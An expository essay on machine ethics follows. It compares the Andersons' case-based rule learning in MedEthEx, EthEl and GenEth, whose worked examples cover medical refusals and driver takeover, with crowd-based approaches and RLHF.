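# Learning ethics from expert-judged cases and from crowd preferences

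## Two ways to teach a machine from judged cases

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that can act on ethical considerations. Computer ethics, an older subject, studies how people ought to use machines. Machine ethics came together under its present name in 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Two of the symposium's chairs, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, spent the following years on a method in which ethicists judge particular cases and a program works out a rule that fits their verdicts. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn much of their conduct from the choices that many people, few of them ethicists, make between pairs of answers.

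Small examples show most easily why a machine should need ethics. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, start with a bank's cash dispenser, which must give money only to the right person and keep the customer's business private. Its designers can foresee nearly everything it will do, so they can build in the safeguards. But a robot that looks after an old person will meet situations that nobody foresaw. The Andersons describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, has her show it the empty pillbox and then lectures her on why taking it is important, while a relative watches online. If she is a competent adult, the robot has put her health ahead of her right to decide for herself, an ethical choice its designers may not have noticed they had made.

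The philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents shaped the Andersons' aims. An implicit ethical agent, such as the cash dispenser, behaves acceptably because its programmers followed ethical principles when they built it. An explicit ethical agent has its own principles and calculates from them what to do. The Andersons wanted to build the explicit kind because it could cite a principle to justify its actions when asked, but they still had to find that principle.

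### Duties that can override one another

They looked for it in the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) rejected Immanuel Kant's view that duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth have no exceptions. He also rejected the view of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall that our only duty is to produce the most good. Ross thought that neither theory matched what people actually think. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and come across the victims of an accident on the way, you should stop and help. The promise still counts against stopping, but the need of the injured counts for more.

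Ross used the term *prima facie duty* for an obligation of this sort, which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. He apologised for the phrase because the Latin suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. His first list had seven duties: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit (justice), doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he then reduced the list to five by including justice and self-improvement in the duty to do good.

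Ross gave some guidance on what to do when two of these duties conflict. He held that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. He also thought that a promise worth 1,000 units of good to one person should be kept even if breaking it would bring 1,001 units to someone else, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking it. He did not say how much larger, and he did not believe that anyone could. On his account, we can be certain that promises matter and still have only a "considered opinion" about what to do in a particular case. He wrote that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" about what to do from the several duties, and he compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is on the whole when some of its qualities are fine and others are not.

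John Rawls objected in 1971 that a theory without criteria for weighing its principles is "but half a conception", because people who weigh them differently have no further basis for argument. Ross had in effect already answered that loyalty to the facts matters more than a neat system. A person may find that answer tolerable, but a programmer cannot use it, since the program needs an instruction for cases where two duties conflict.

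Beauchamp and Childress gave medicine its own short list of principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook whose first edition is dated 1979. The four principles are respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide), nonmaleficence (not harming), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Childress was influenced by Ross, while Beauchamp leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, but they found that they could agree on the principles without settling the theory. All four bind only prima facie. Critics have often said that the book puts autonomy first, but Beauchamp and Childress deny that any principle outranks another in advance.

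So their theory has the same gap as Ross's. They fill it with "balancing", or reasoning about which norm should prevail in the case at hand. *Compassionate Principlism*, which proposes an alternative to their framework, retells one of their examples. A doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another day and whether a colleague could take over. These questions are sensible, but nobody could follow them as a step-by-step procedure.

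The Andersons proposed to get the missing procedure from cases. Ross thought that people learn general principles this way. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls do, and eventually grasps the arithmetic. Similarly, people see that keeping particular promises is right before they see that promises bind in general. Ross applied this idea only to the separate duties. The Andersons extended it to weighing duties against each other, using a method from Ross's critic Rawls, who had suggested refining principles against particular judgements until the two agree. If ethicists give clear verdicts on enough conflicts between duties, those verdicts might imply a rule that nobody has yet written down.

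### A rule from verdicts, a reward from choices

A *case*, in this method, is a situation with two possible actions and a verdict on which is better. For example, a patient refuses a treatment, and the nurse can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Someone describes each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty at stake, and ethicists supply the verdict. The program looks for a written rule that approves the better action and rejects the worse one in every case it has seen. It starts with a rule so broad that it approves everything, then narrows or adds to the rule when it gets cases wrong. Computer scientists call this technique inductive logic programming, and the Andersons and a colleague first used it for this purpose in MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas. The resulting rule is a sentence or two long, and a doctor could read it, dispute it and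 apply it by hand.

Learning a reward starts with a person comparing two answers to the same request and marking the better one, usually without giving a reason. Many people do this many thousands of times, and most of them are crowd workers who were not chosen for their knowledge of ethics. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a single number, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody lists the duties involved, and the procedure does not produce a written rule.

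Despite their differences, both methods learn from judgements that one thing is better than another, and neither asks the judge for a theory. Both assume that people can pick the better of two options more reliably than they can state what makes it better, which is close to what Ross believed about the promise and the accident. Each judgement also supplies a negative example, since a verdict that the first action beats the second rules out the reverse. The Andersons made their negative examples by swapping the order of the two actions. Both methods can recover from one judge's mistake if other cases correct it, but they will reproduce a mistake that all the judges share.

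### The argument of 2005

Participants at the symposium already disagreed about whose judgements a machine should learn from. The contents list published by AAAI (2005) includes papers on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a robot designed along utilitarian lines and what artificial intelligence can teach philosophers about moral thinking. The Andersons held that ethics is a long-studied discipline that goes far beyond laypeople's intuitions. Anderson and Anderson later advised their technical colleagues to defer to ethicists on when a machine's behaviour raises an ethical issue and on what behaviour is acceptable. The Andersons thought it unwise to build machines that act on their own in areas where ethicists disagree. They therefore relied on agreement among experts both for verdicts and for deciding where a machine might safely operate. This is partly why they began with medicine,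 where ethicists had spent years arguing over real cases for hospitals and had come to agree on many of them.

Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, of Hokkaido University, had been building conversational programs and were beginning to think about household robots. They found philosophers' rules of little help. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to harm people, but a kitchen robot would not know what counts as harm. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed finding this out from the web, because "most of people behave ethically without learning ethics", much as they speak without studying grammar. They asked whether it would be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few".

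Their program, GENTA, searched Japanese web pages and took two main measurements. "Positiveness" compared how often people wrote that they liked or loved a thing with how often they disliked or hated it, counting "love" and "hate" 1.3 times as heavily. (The printed formula puts the dislikes on top, which would give hated things high scores, but the rest of the paper makes clear that they meant the opposite.) Beer scored high and warm beer scored low. "Usualness" checked whether a combination of words appeared at all, and treated its absence as a sign of something abnormal. The program also collected typical sequences of events, so that escaping, which is neutral on its own, became negative as part of a robbery. Rzepka and Araki liked that relying on frequency kept the program focused on ordinary life. They found about 40.9 times more information on the web about what to do after cutting a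 finger than about what to do when ruling the world, and suggested that a robot could ignore options below some threshold.

None of this was yet a test of ethics. The safety mechanism was still a plan, in which a simulated robot in a small flat would deal with fires and intruders while its owner was out. Rzepka and Araki expected many failures, and they asked whom a burglar would sue if the robot injured him because most of society would have done the same.

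The Andersons discussed the proposal in print two years later. They left open whether people would be comfortable with such a machine, but expected users to demand better-than-average conduct from it. They also objected to majority morality more generally, because if right simply means what most people in a society approve of, nobody can criticise a society that approves of slavery.

The Andersons' point about average conduct applies to a program that counts what people usually do, but less to one that counts what they approve of. The two can differ; for example, many people who lie to get out of a dinner think badly of lying. The 2005 design mixed them. Its usualness measure tracked common behaviour, and the stated aim was a robot that chooses as most people in its culture do, so the Andersons were right about that part. In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*,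 Rzepka and Araki (2014) relied on opinions instead, arguing that most people are ethically correct when they judge others, even if they are wrong about their reasons.

By then they had a working system that took a short phrase as input, such as "to poison a dog". It gathered sentences containing the phrase, along with the sentences around them, and used two word lists to count the good and bad things that followed the act. The lists covered emotions, drawn from Japanese literature, and social consequences such as praise, scolding and punishment, based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The system then rated the act from -5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). It adopted the crowd's verdict only if more than two thirds of users agreed, and otherwise avoided the action.

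Rzepka and Araki's system matched people's answers in 77.8% of cases. That figure measures how well web text predicts survey answers, not whether the web writers or the respondents were right. Most errors came from missing context, such as whether someone stole a car to help another person or for fun. Rzepka and Araki also doubted the crowd, asking "Are most of us really correct?" and conceding that anonymous Japanese bloggers may not represent Japanese society. They proposed checking the crowd's beliefs against trustworthy sources such as highly cited research papers, which would bring back reliance on experts. They later worked with Masashi Takeshita on a Japanese dataset of commonsense moral judgements, and concern about relying on numbers has continued in this kind of work. *JETHICS* (2025), a more recent Japanese dataset, warns that only three or four people labelled each example, too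 few to show that an action is right even if a whole society's agreement would settle the matter.

### Who judges, and what form the result takes

After reviewers rejected a paper by Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hibbard complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that nearly every symposium paper on implementation expressed ethics in logic, although intelligence consists mostly of learning from reward. Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine builds its own picture of the world from experience, and that this picture is liable to override ethics written as logical rules. The complaint was a little unfair, since it overlooked Rzepka and Araki's use of statistics. The rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), proposed machines whose reward is people's long-term satisfaction with their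 lives. The machines would attend first to the least happy, so that a majority could not use them to oppress a minority. The paper reported no experiment, but it combined everyone's welfare and a learned reward in one design years before RLHF was applied to language models.

Hibbard's objection to logic is about the form of what the machine learns, while the Andersons' objection to the crowd is about who judges the cases. The two are easy to confuse because certain forms and judges have tended to appear together. The Andersons had ethicists and a written rule, and RLHF usually has crowd workers and a score from a neural network. But the rule is readable and the network opaque because of their form, regardless of who judged the cases.

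Either method can learn from experts or from the public. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on judged cases of killing and letting die, a subject philosophers have long debated. It gave plausible answers to new cases but produced no principle that people could read. Ethicists could compare chatbot answers, and a reward model would learn from their choices as it learns from anyone's. A thousand members of the public could also judge the Andersons' medical cases. The logic program would search their verdicts for a rule in the same way, and would find one as long as the majority verdicts did not contradict each other.

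## How MedEthEx learned a rule from four medical cases

The Andersons' medical cases all involved one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment and the doctor or nurse must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade him. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described how MedEthEx learned to advise on this choice. Chris Armen, a computer scientist, joined the Andersons for the work.

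The choice is hard because a competent adult can still make a decision that is not entirely his own. The team counted a refusal as fully autonomous only if it met three conditions. The patient has to understand his illness and what will probably happen without treatment. He has to be free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money. He also has to be free of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears that will probably pass. If a refusal doesn't meet all three, the doctor has some reason to raise the matter again, but doing so still means questioning what the patient has said he wants.

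Before MedEthEx, the team built Jeremy, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Its user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, from +2 to -2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the products for each action and chose the action with the highest total. This was easy to program, but choosing the highest total can mean killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong. So the team switched to several separate duties, as Ross had proposed. They kept the idea of a graded scale, with the strength of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected combined into one number.

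### What the scores mean

The team used three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, leaving out justice, which this dilemma does not involve. They gave every score a fixed meaning.

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | Accepting a refusal that seems fully autonomous |
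| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve quality of life somewhat | Accepting a refusal that does not seem fully autonomous |
| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve quality of life | Not used |
| -1 | It will probably lead to some harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved quality of life somewhat | Trying again to change the patient's mind |
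| -2 | It will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved quality of life significantly | Not used (this would mean forcing treatment) |

This scheme allows only 18 cases (3 × 3 × 2). The two actions have opposite scores on harm and benefit, so if accepting the refusal leads to some harm (-1), trying again prevents some harm (+1). That leaves three levels of harm (none, some, severe), three levels of lost benefit, and two possible autonomy scores for accepting the refusal (+1 or +2), since trying again always scores -1.

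The mirroring depends on an unstated assumption that a second attempt at persuasion will work, because trying again gets full credit for the harm that treatment would prevent. It probably will not work with a patient whose objection goes back many years. Jeremy prompted its user for a probability at this point, but MedEthEx does not.

A doctor answers MedEthEx's questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into scores using decision paths that the team drew up with ethicists' advice. Much of the ethical judgement therefore happens before any rule applies. For example, someone has to decide whether a patient's refusal comes from settled conviction or from fear, and the scores depend on that decision.

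### Four patients

The team trained MedEthEx on four cases, taking the right answers from a published discussion by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist.

The first patient has an infection that will probably kill him unless he takes an antibiotic, which would almost certainly cure it. He refuses because long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. The doctor should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. Another patient has a virus that will run its course with or without treatment. He refuses a drug that could ease some of the symptoms because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept this refusal too, even though it rests on a mistake, because so little is at stake.

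In the other two cases, the doctor should try again. In one, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, fairly free of pain, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. In the other, a man with a large harmless growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery that could transform his life. People have repeatedly rejected him because of the growth, his career has suffered, and he has decided that being an outcast is his lot in life. His doctor believes he is refusing because he is depressed.

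Each action gets a score for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's gives three differentials, and a positive differential means the duty favours the better action. For the antibiotic patient the differentials are -4, -4 and +3, so nonmaleficence and beneficence both favour trying again as strongly as the scale allows, and only autonomy favours the better action.

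| Patient | Better action | Scores for accepting | Scores for trying again | Differentials | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | -2, -2, +2 | +2, +2, -1 | -4, -4, +3 | +4, +4, -3 |
| Rumour | Accept | 0, -1, +1 | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -2, +2 | 0, +2, -2 |
| Cancer | Try again | -1, -1, +1 | +1, +1, -1 | +2, +2, -2 | -2, -2, +2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0, -2, +1 | 0, +2, -1 | 0, +4, -2 | 0, -4, +2 |

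The last column holds the negative examples, which are made by swapping the two actions in each case and so reversing every sign. The four verdicts therefore give the program eight examples, four true and four false.

### Raising the lower bounds

The team chose inductive logic programming because nobody knew beforehand how the three duties relate, including whether one always outranks another or only sometimes does. A fixed weight for each duty cannot reproduce these verdicts. The team wanted rules that could express less regular relationships and that people could read and check for contradictions. The rule had to be complete (covering every true example) and consistent (covering no false one).

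A rule in MedEthEx consists of clauses, each of which sets a lower bound for each of the three differentials. One action beats the other if its differentials reach all three bounds in at least one clause. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) gives the clearest account of the search, though it describes a later program that learns in the same way. The search starts with a single clause whose bounds are as low as possible, so every example passes, true or false. The program then raises the bounds until no false example passes. If that also excludes some true examples, it adds a new clause with the lowest possible bounds and raises those too, repeating this until the clauses together admit every true example and no false ones.

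The search starts with the clause -4, -4, -4 because -4 is the lowest possible differential. Suppose the clause has to include the antibiotic patient (-4, -4, +3). His harm and benefit differentials are already at the minimum, so raising either of those bounds would exclude him, and only the autonomy bound can rise. Two of the false examples have an autonomy differential of +2, so that bound has to rise to 3. The clause then includes the antibiotic patient and none of the false examples, but it excludes the other three patients.

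A new clause for the rumour patient (0, -2, +2) needs all three bounds. An autonomy bound of -1 removes the swapped antibiotic and rumour cases, a nonmaleficence bound of -1 removes the swapped cancer case, and a beneficence bound of -3 removes the swapped facial-growth case. For the cancer patient (+2, +2, -2), a nonmaleficence bound of 1 removes every false example except the swapped antibiotic case, which an autonomy bound of -2 removes. For the facial-growth patient (0, +4, -2), a beneficence bound of 3 removes the same false examples as the cancer patient's nonmaleficence bound, and an autonomy bound of -2 again removes the swapped antibiotic case. The resulting four clauses match those that Anderson and colleagues printed.

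| Clause learned from | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic patient | -4 | -4 | 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal |
| Rumour patient | -1 | -3 | -1 | Accept if no harm will follow and the patient will not lose a major benefit |
| Cancer patient | 1 | -4 | -2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm will follow |
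| Facial-growth patient | -4 | 3 | -2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient will lose a major benefit |

A lower bound of -4 has no effect, since no differential can be lower. The meaning of the other bounds depends on which values can occur. The autonomy differential is always +2 or +3 for accepting a refusal and -2 or -3 for trying again. So only accepting can meet a bound of -1, and only accepting a fully autonomous refusal can meet a bound of 3. Trying again meets a bound of -2 if and only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous. Harm and benefit differentials are always even, so a bound of -3 on beneficence has the same effect as -2.

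Each patient's differentials satisfy the clause learned from his case. Together, the clauses mean that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson described another patient whose case can test the rule. He too refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and understands the consequences, but the complications he risks are mild. Accepting his decision scores -1, -1 and +2, and trying again to change his mind scores +1, +1 and -1, so the differentials for accepting are -2, -2 and +3. These satisfy the first clause, so accepting beats trying again. The program also has to test the reverse, with differentials of +2, +2 and -3, which fails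 every clause because none allows an autonomy differential of -3. MedEthEx therefore outputs "accept", which the Andersons say is what medical ethicists would recommend.

### Whether four cases were enough

The team's main result was that a rule learned from four cases also answered the other 14 correctly. The count holds up when all 18 cases are run through the rule's four clauses. Each case gets exactly one answer, and the answers fall into four groups.

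| Refusal | Number of cases | Answer | Training case in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 9 | Accept | Antibiotic |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm, at most some benefit lost | 2 | Accept | Rumour |
| Not fully autonomous, some or severe harm | 6 | Try again | Cancer |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm, a major benefit lost | 1 | Try again | Facial growth |

One training case lies in each group. That is unlikely to happen by accident, since four cases drawn at random from the 18 would fall one in each group only about 3.5% of the time. The facial-growth patient is the only member of his group, so his clause settles no case except his own that the cancer patient's clause has not already settled. (The paper describes his clause as covering the last of the remaining cases, but by its own count the other three clauses had already taken care of all 14.)

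The antibiotic patient was a particularly good choice because the doctor should accept his refusal even though he stands to lose his life and has the most to gain from treatment. The doctor should therefore also accept a fully autonomous refusal when less is at stake, which settles eight more cases without any learning. The same reasoning, that a case at least as strong on every duty must get the same answer, settles four others. So 12 of the 14 unseen cases follow from the four verdicts by common sense. The nine fully autonomous refusals, half of the whole set, are also the least disputed part of medical ethics. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) called MedEthEx pioneering in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, but pointed out that the law already gives patients with full decisional capacity the right to refuse treatment, and that many other clinical dilemmas are much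 more controversial.

The program had to extrapolate to the remaining two cases, in which the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient faces some or severe harm but would lose no other benefit. Anderson and colleagues admitted that some of the space their clauses covered was "somewhat speculative", but argued that an area with no false examples can count as safe until someone finds one there.

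One of these two cases matters for the team's claim that the learned rule supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to do good. They reasoned that, under the rule, any harm justifies trying again, while only a major loss of benefit does. But a different rule fits the four verdicts equally well. Under this rule, some harm counts as one point and severe harm as two, lost benefit is scored the same way, and the doctor challenges a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the total is at least two. The cancer patient has two points (one of each kind), the facial-growth patient has two and the rumour patient has one, so the rule matches every verdict. It gives harm and lost benefit equal weight, yet it differs from the learned rule in only one of the 18 cases. In that case, the patient faces some harm and no lost benefit, and the doctor accepts the refusal.

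Anderson and Anderson reported that the learned rule gives the correct answer in all 14 other cases, and if that is right, the doctor should try again with this patient. The support for Ross then comes from the verdict on that patient, since the four training cases alone leave the question open. That support is also less direct than it looks, because Ross was contrasting injuring people with helping them. When a doctor accepts a refusal, the illness does the damage. MedEthEx scores the failure to prevent that damage as a violation of nonmaleficence, but many people would class it as a failure to help.

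Leaving out a training case shows how far the program can extend a verdict. If the facial-growth patient and his negative example (0, -4, +2) are removed, the clause learned from the rumour patient keeps its beneficence bound at -4, because the bound was raised to -3 only to exclude that example. The clause then covers any refusal that leads to no harm, however much benefit the patient loses. Accepting the facial-growth patient's refusal has the differentials 0, -4 and +2, so it satisfies this clause. Trying again has the differentials 0, +4 and -2, and it fails the cancer patient's clause because no harm is involved. The program would output "accept", and the man would be left with his growth and his depression without anyone talking to him again about treatment.

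The other three cases are also necessary. Without the cancer patient's case, the program would output "accept" for him. Without the rumour patient's case, it would output "try again" for that patient, because it is built to bound as few duties as possible. Leaving out the antibiotic patient's case would cause the most errors. Harm or lost benefit could then outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, and the program would output "try again" for seven of the nine patients whose refusals doctors should accept.

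So the four cases were enough only because they included an example from each group. The program found the boundaries between the groups, but it could not discover a group that had no example. When a group was missing, it returned a wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty. The error would be easy to fix once someone noticed it, because adding the missing patient is enough to restore the right rule.

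### The comparison with Rawls

The team thought the plausible rule MedEthEx learned gave "credence to Rawls' method of reflective equilibrium", which the Andersons had borrowed for weighing duties. In their version, the program abstracts a principle from some verdicts, and the team tests it on further cases and refines it where it fails. They cited Rawls (1951), *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, for the method.

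In that paper, Rawls asked for an "explication" of the verdicts of competent judges, meaning a set of principles that anyone could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts, "case by case". The judges need not give reasons. An explication can be shown to fail only by finding a case where it gives no answer or contradicts the judges, which is almost the same as requiring a learned rule to be complete and consistent. Rawls also wanted the principles to be in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand, and the MedEthEx rule meets that requirement.

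Rawls was stricter than the team about which verdicts could count. He excluded hypothetical cases and required real conflicts of interest, judged after a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned had a chance to speak. The four patient cases, by contrast, are short sketches of conflicts between duties. Rawls also required that judges not reach their verdicts by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, because a principle isn't supported by its agreement with verdicts that people used it to reach.

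The antibiotic case may not meet this last condition. The team explained its verdict by stating that a healthcare worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, even when the worker disagrees with it. From that case the program learned the clause "accept any fully autonomous refusal". The ethicists may have judged first and found the reason afterwards, as Rawls would have wished, but we can't tell from the paper. If the reason came first, the program recovered a principle that the ethicists had already used to judge the case. That would weaken the Andersons' belief that nobody had stated the full rule before, at least for the half of the cases that this clause decides. It would not affect the part of the rule about refusals that are not fully autonomous, which sets how much harm or lost benefit is enough to justify challenging them.

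In the method that philosophers now call reflective equilibrium, people can revise their verdicts as well as their principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, someone who finds an appealing principle at odds with a verdict may give up the verdict. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, along with anything relevant from psychology or other fields. In the narrow version, people fit principles to the judgements they started with and make only minor corrections.

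MedEthEx sits at the narrow end. It can revise its rule when a new verdict contradicts it, but it never revises a verdict to fit the rule. If the team had entered a wrong verdict about the cancer patient, the program would have worked out a rule to fit it. The program also didn't compare rival rules on their merits. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that other sets of clauses would cover the same cases, and that theirs reflected the program's bias toward few bounds. A philosopher comparing the learned rule with the points rule described above would ask whether allowing a small harm is worse than allowing a small loss of benefit, but the program had no way to do this. The team never had to revise the first rule either, because it agreed with all 14 remaining cases.

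## Reminder robots, GenEth and the test against ethicists

MedEthEx gave advice that a doctor could ignore. The Andersons then put the same rule into EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare"), a program that acts on its own output. EthEl reminds old people to take their medicine. If someone ignores a reminder, it decides whether to leave the matter alone or tell an overseer, usually a doctor. The robot in the demonstration video, which lectured a woman about her pills while a relative watched, had no rule for making these choices.

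The rule could carry over because the new dilemma also involves harm, benefit and autonomy, with reminding a patient or reporting a refusal taking the place of trying again to change the patient's mind. Unlike MedEthEx, which scores a patient once from a doctor's answers, EthEl has to keep rescoring because a missed dose matters more as the hours pass.

The overseer enters five things: when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable), how many hours that harm would take to occur, the most benefit the medicine could bring, and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. The program uses these to calculate how quickly the scores should change. As time passes, it raises the scores for reminding and lowers those for not reminding. Once the patient disregards a reminder, it also raises the scores for notifying and lowers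 those for not notifying.

Suppose missing a dose would cause considerable harm after four hours, and the harm score rises evenly in whole steps, to 1 after two hours and 2 after four. Under the MedEthEx rule, any harm justifies a challenge, so the program would step in after two hours. If the medicine only brought a benefit, the rule would require a major loss of benefit, so the program would wait the full four hours. It would never step in over a medicine whose benefit was slight.

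### The first robot

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), the Andersons described putting the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer. Its only options were to remind the patient, remind them again later, accept the refusal or report it. The Andersons believed Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

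The robot's principle omits a condition from MedEthEx, in which a healthcare worker challenges a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. As Scientific American printed the principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would deprive the patient of a major benefit. The article assumes that the patient is a competent adult, but none of the overseer's five entries concerns the patient's reasons, so the robot cannot tell a settled conviction from forgetfulness. It would send reminders to the man who refused an antibiotic on religious grounds and email his doctor, even though doctors should accept his decision.

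This matters less for a reminder than it would for treatment. Many missed doses are oversights, and a doctor who receives the email can still respect the refusal. But the robot still overrides a fully autonomous decision in a small way.

### GenEth: starting without a list of duties

MedEthEx and EthEl both began with three duties that Beauchamp and Childress had named. Nobody had drawn up a comparable list for driving or for search and rescue. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) proposed that a program could learn the relevant features, the duties and the principle together, through a dialogue with ethicists. They presented such a program, GenEth, in 2014 and published a version of the work in *Paladyn* in November 2018.

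GenEth starts with no features. An ethicist describes a kind of dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters a case. For each action, the ethicist names the ethically relevant features and gives a whole number for how far each is present or absent, then marks the better action. From this choice, the program infers a duty to maximise any feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise any feature that is absent from the better action or present in the worse one. GenEth then searches for a rule by raising lower bounds, as MedEthEx did.

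The program also checks for contradictions. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, the same action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. When an ethicist enters such a pair with opposite verdicts and stands by both, the description must have missed a difference between the cases. The ethicist can then name a feature that only one case has, or use a wider scale that separates a slight degree of a feature from a serious one. The list of duties and the scales grow as the cases require.

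Anderson and Anderson illustrated this with the question of whether a car should take over from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. They used six cases and five duties. The table gives the differentials.

| Case | Better action | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
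| 2. The driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | -2 | +2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a hay bale with another car close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | -2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. The driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | -2 | +4 | 0 |
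| 6. The driver has not braked for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | Take control | 0 | 0 | -2 | 0 | +2 |

Cases 1 and 6 show why a missing feature causes a contradiction. Without the column for harm to people, taking control would differ from leaving the driver alone in both cases only by intruding on the driver's autonomy. Yet the ethicist judges it right in case 6 and wrong in case 1. The two verdicts are compatible only if the description includes the person in the road.

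Speeding shows why a finer scale is needed. Suppose an ethicist adds a case with a driver slightly over the limit and says the car should leave the driver alone. On a one-step scale, this driver looks the same as the one in case 5 but gets the opposite verdict. Giving mild speeding one point and serious speeding two removes the contradiction.

### From one case to a principle

After case 1, GenEth has three duties (collision, lane and autonomy), and its rule has only one bound, an autonomy differential of at least -1. In practice this means leaving the driver in control. The rule fails on case 2, where the better action intrudes on autonomy. GenEth then starts again from the loosest possible rule and ends with two clauses. One action is now preferable to another if it is better at keeping the car in lane, or if it is not clearly worse on either lane or autonomy.

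Case 3 brings in two new duties, concerning the speed limit and harm to people, but the rule already gives the right answer and does not change. In case 4 the ethicist widens the scales for collision and harm to run from -2 to +2, and the program needs a third clause. After all six cases there are five. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- It is at least one point better at staying in lane.
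- It is at least one point better at preventing a collision.
- It is at least one point better at preventing harm to people.
- It is at least one point better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than one point worse at preventing harm to people.
- It is no more than one point worse on any of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm to people.

These clauses fit all six verdicts and none of the six reversed cases. (The paper matches case 1 to the fourth clause and case 5 to the fifth, but these should be swapped.) As the Andersons summarise the principle, a car should stay in lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They add that six cases cannot cover everything a driving system would meet, and more cases would probably refine the principle.

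It is easy to find a case by hand in which the principle prefers each of two actions to the other. If the car is about to hit an empty trailer and nobody will be hurt, taking control is two points better on collision and two points worse on autonomy, so the second clause approves it. Leaving the driver in control has the opposite scores, but the last clause approves that too because it sets no bound on collisions.

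The gap comes from case 4, the only case in which the two actions differ on collision. They also differ there by four points on harm to people, so the harm bound in the last clause is enough to exclude the case's reversal. The program therefore never had to learn how to weigh a collision against autonomy when only property is at risk. The Andersons' statement that cars should avoid damage to vehicles is based on a case in which a person was also in danger. Adding the trailer as a seventh case would put a collision bound in the last clause and close the gap.

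MedEthEx's rule, by contrast, gave exactly one answer in each of its 18 possible cases. A domain with five duties and wider scales has many more possible cases, and an ethicist who enters them one at a time may not notice which are missing. GenEth helps somewhat by suggesting what type of case might refine the principle.

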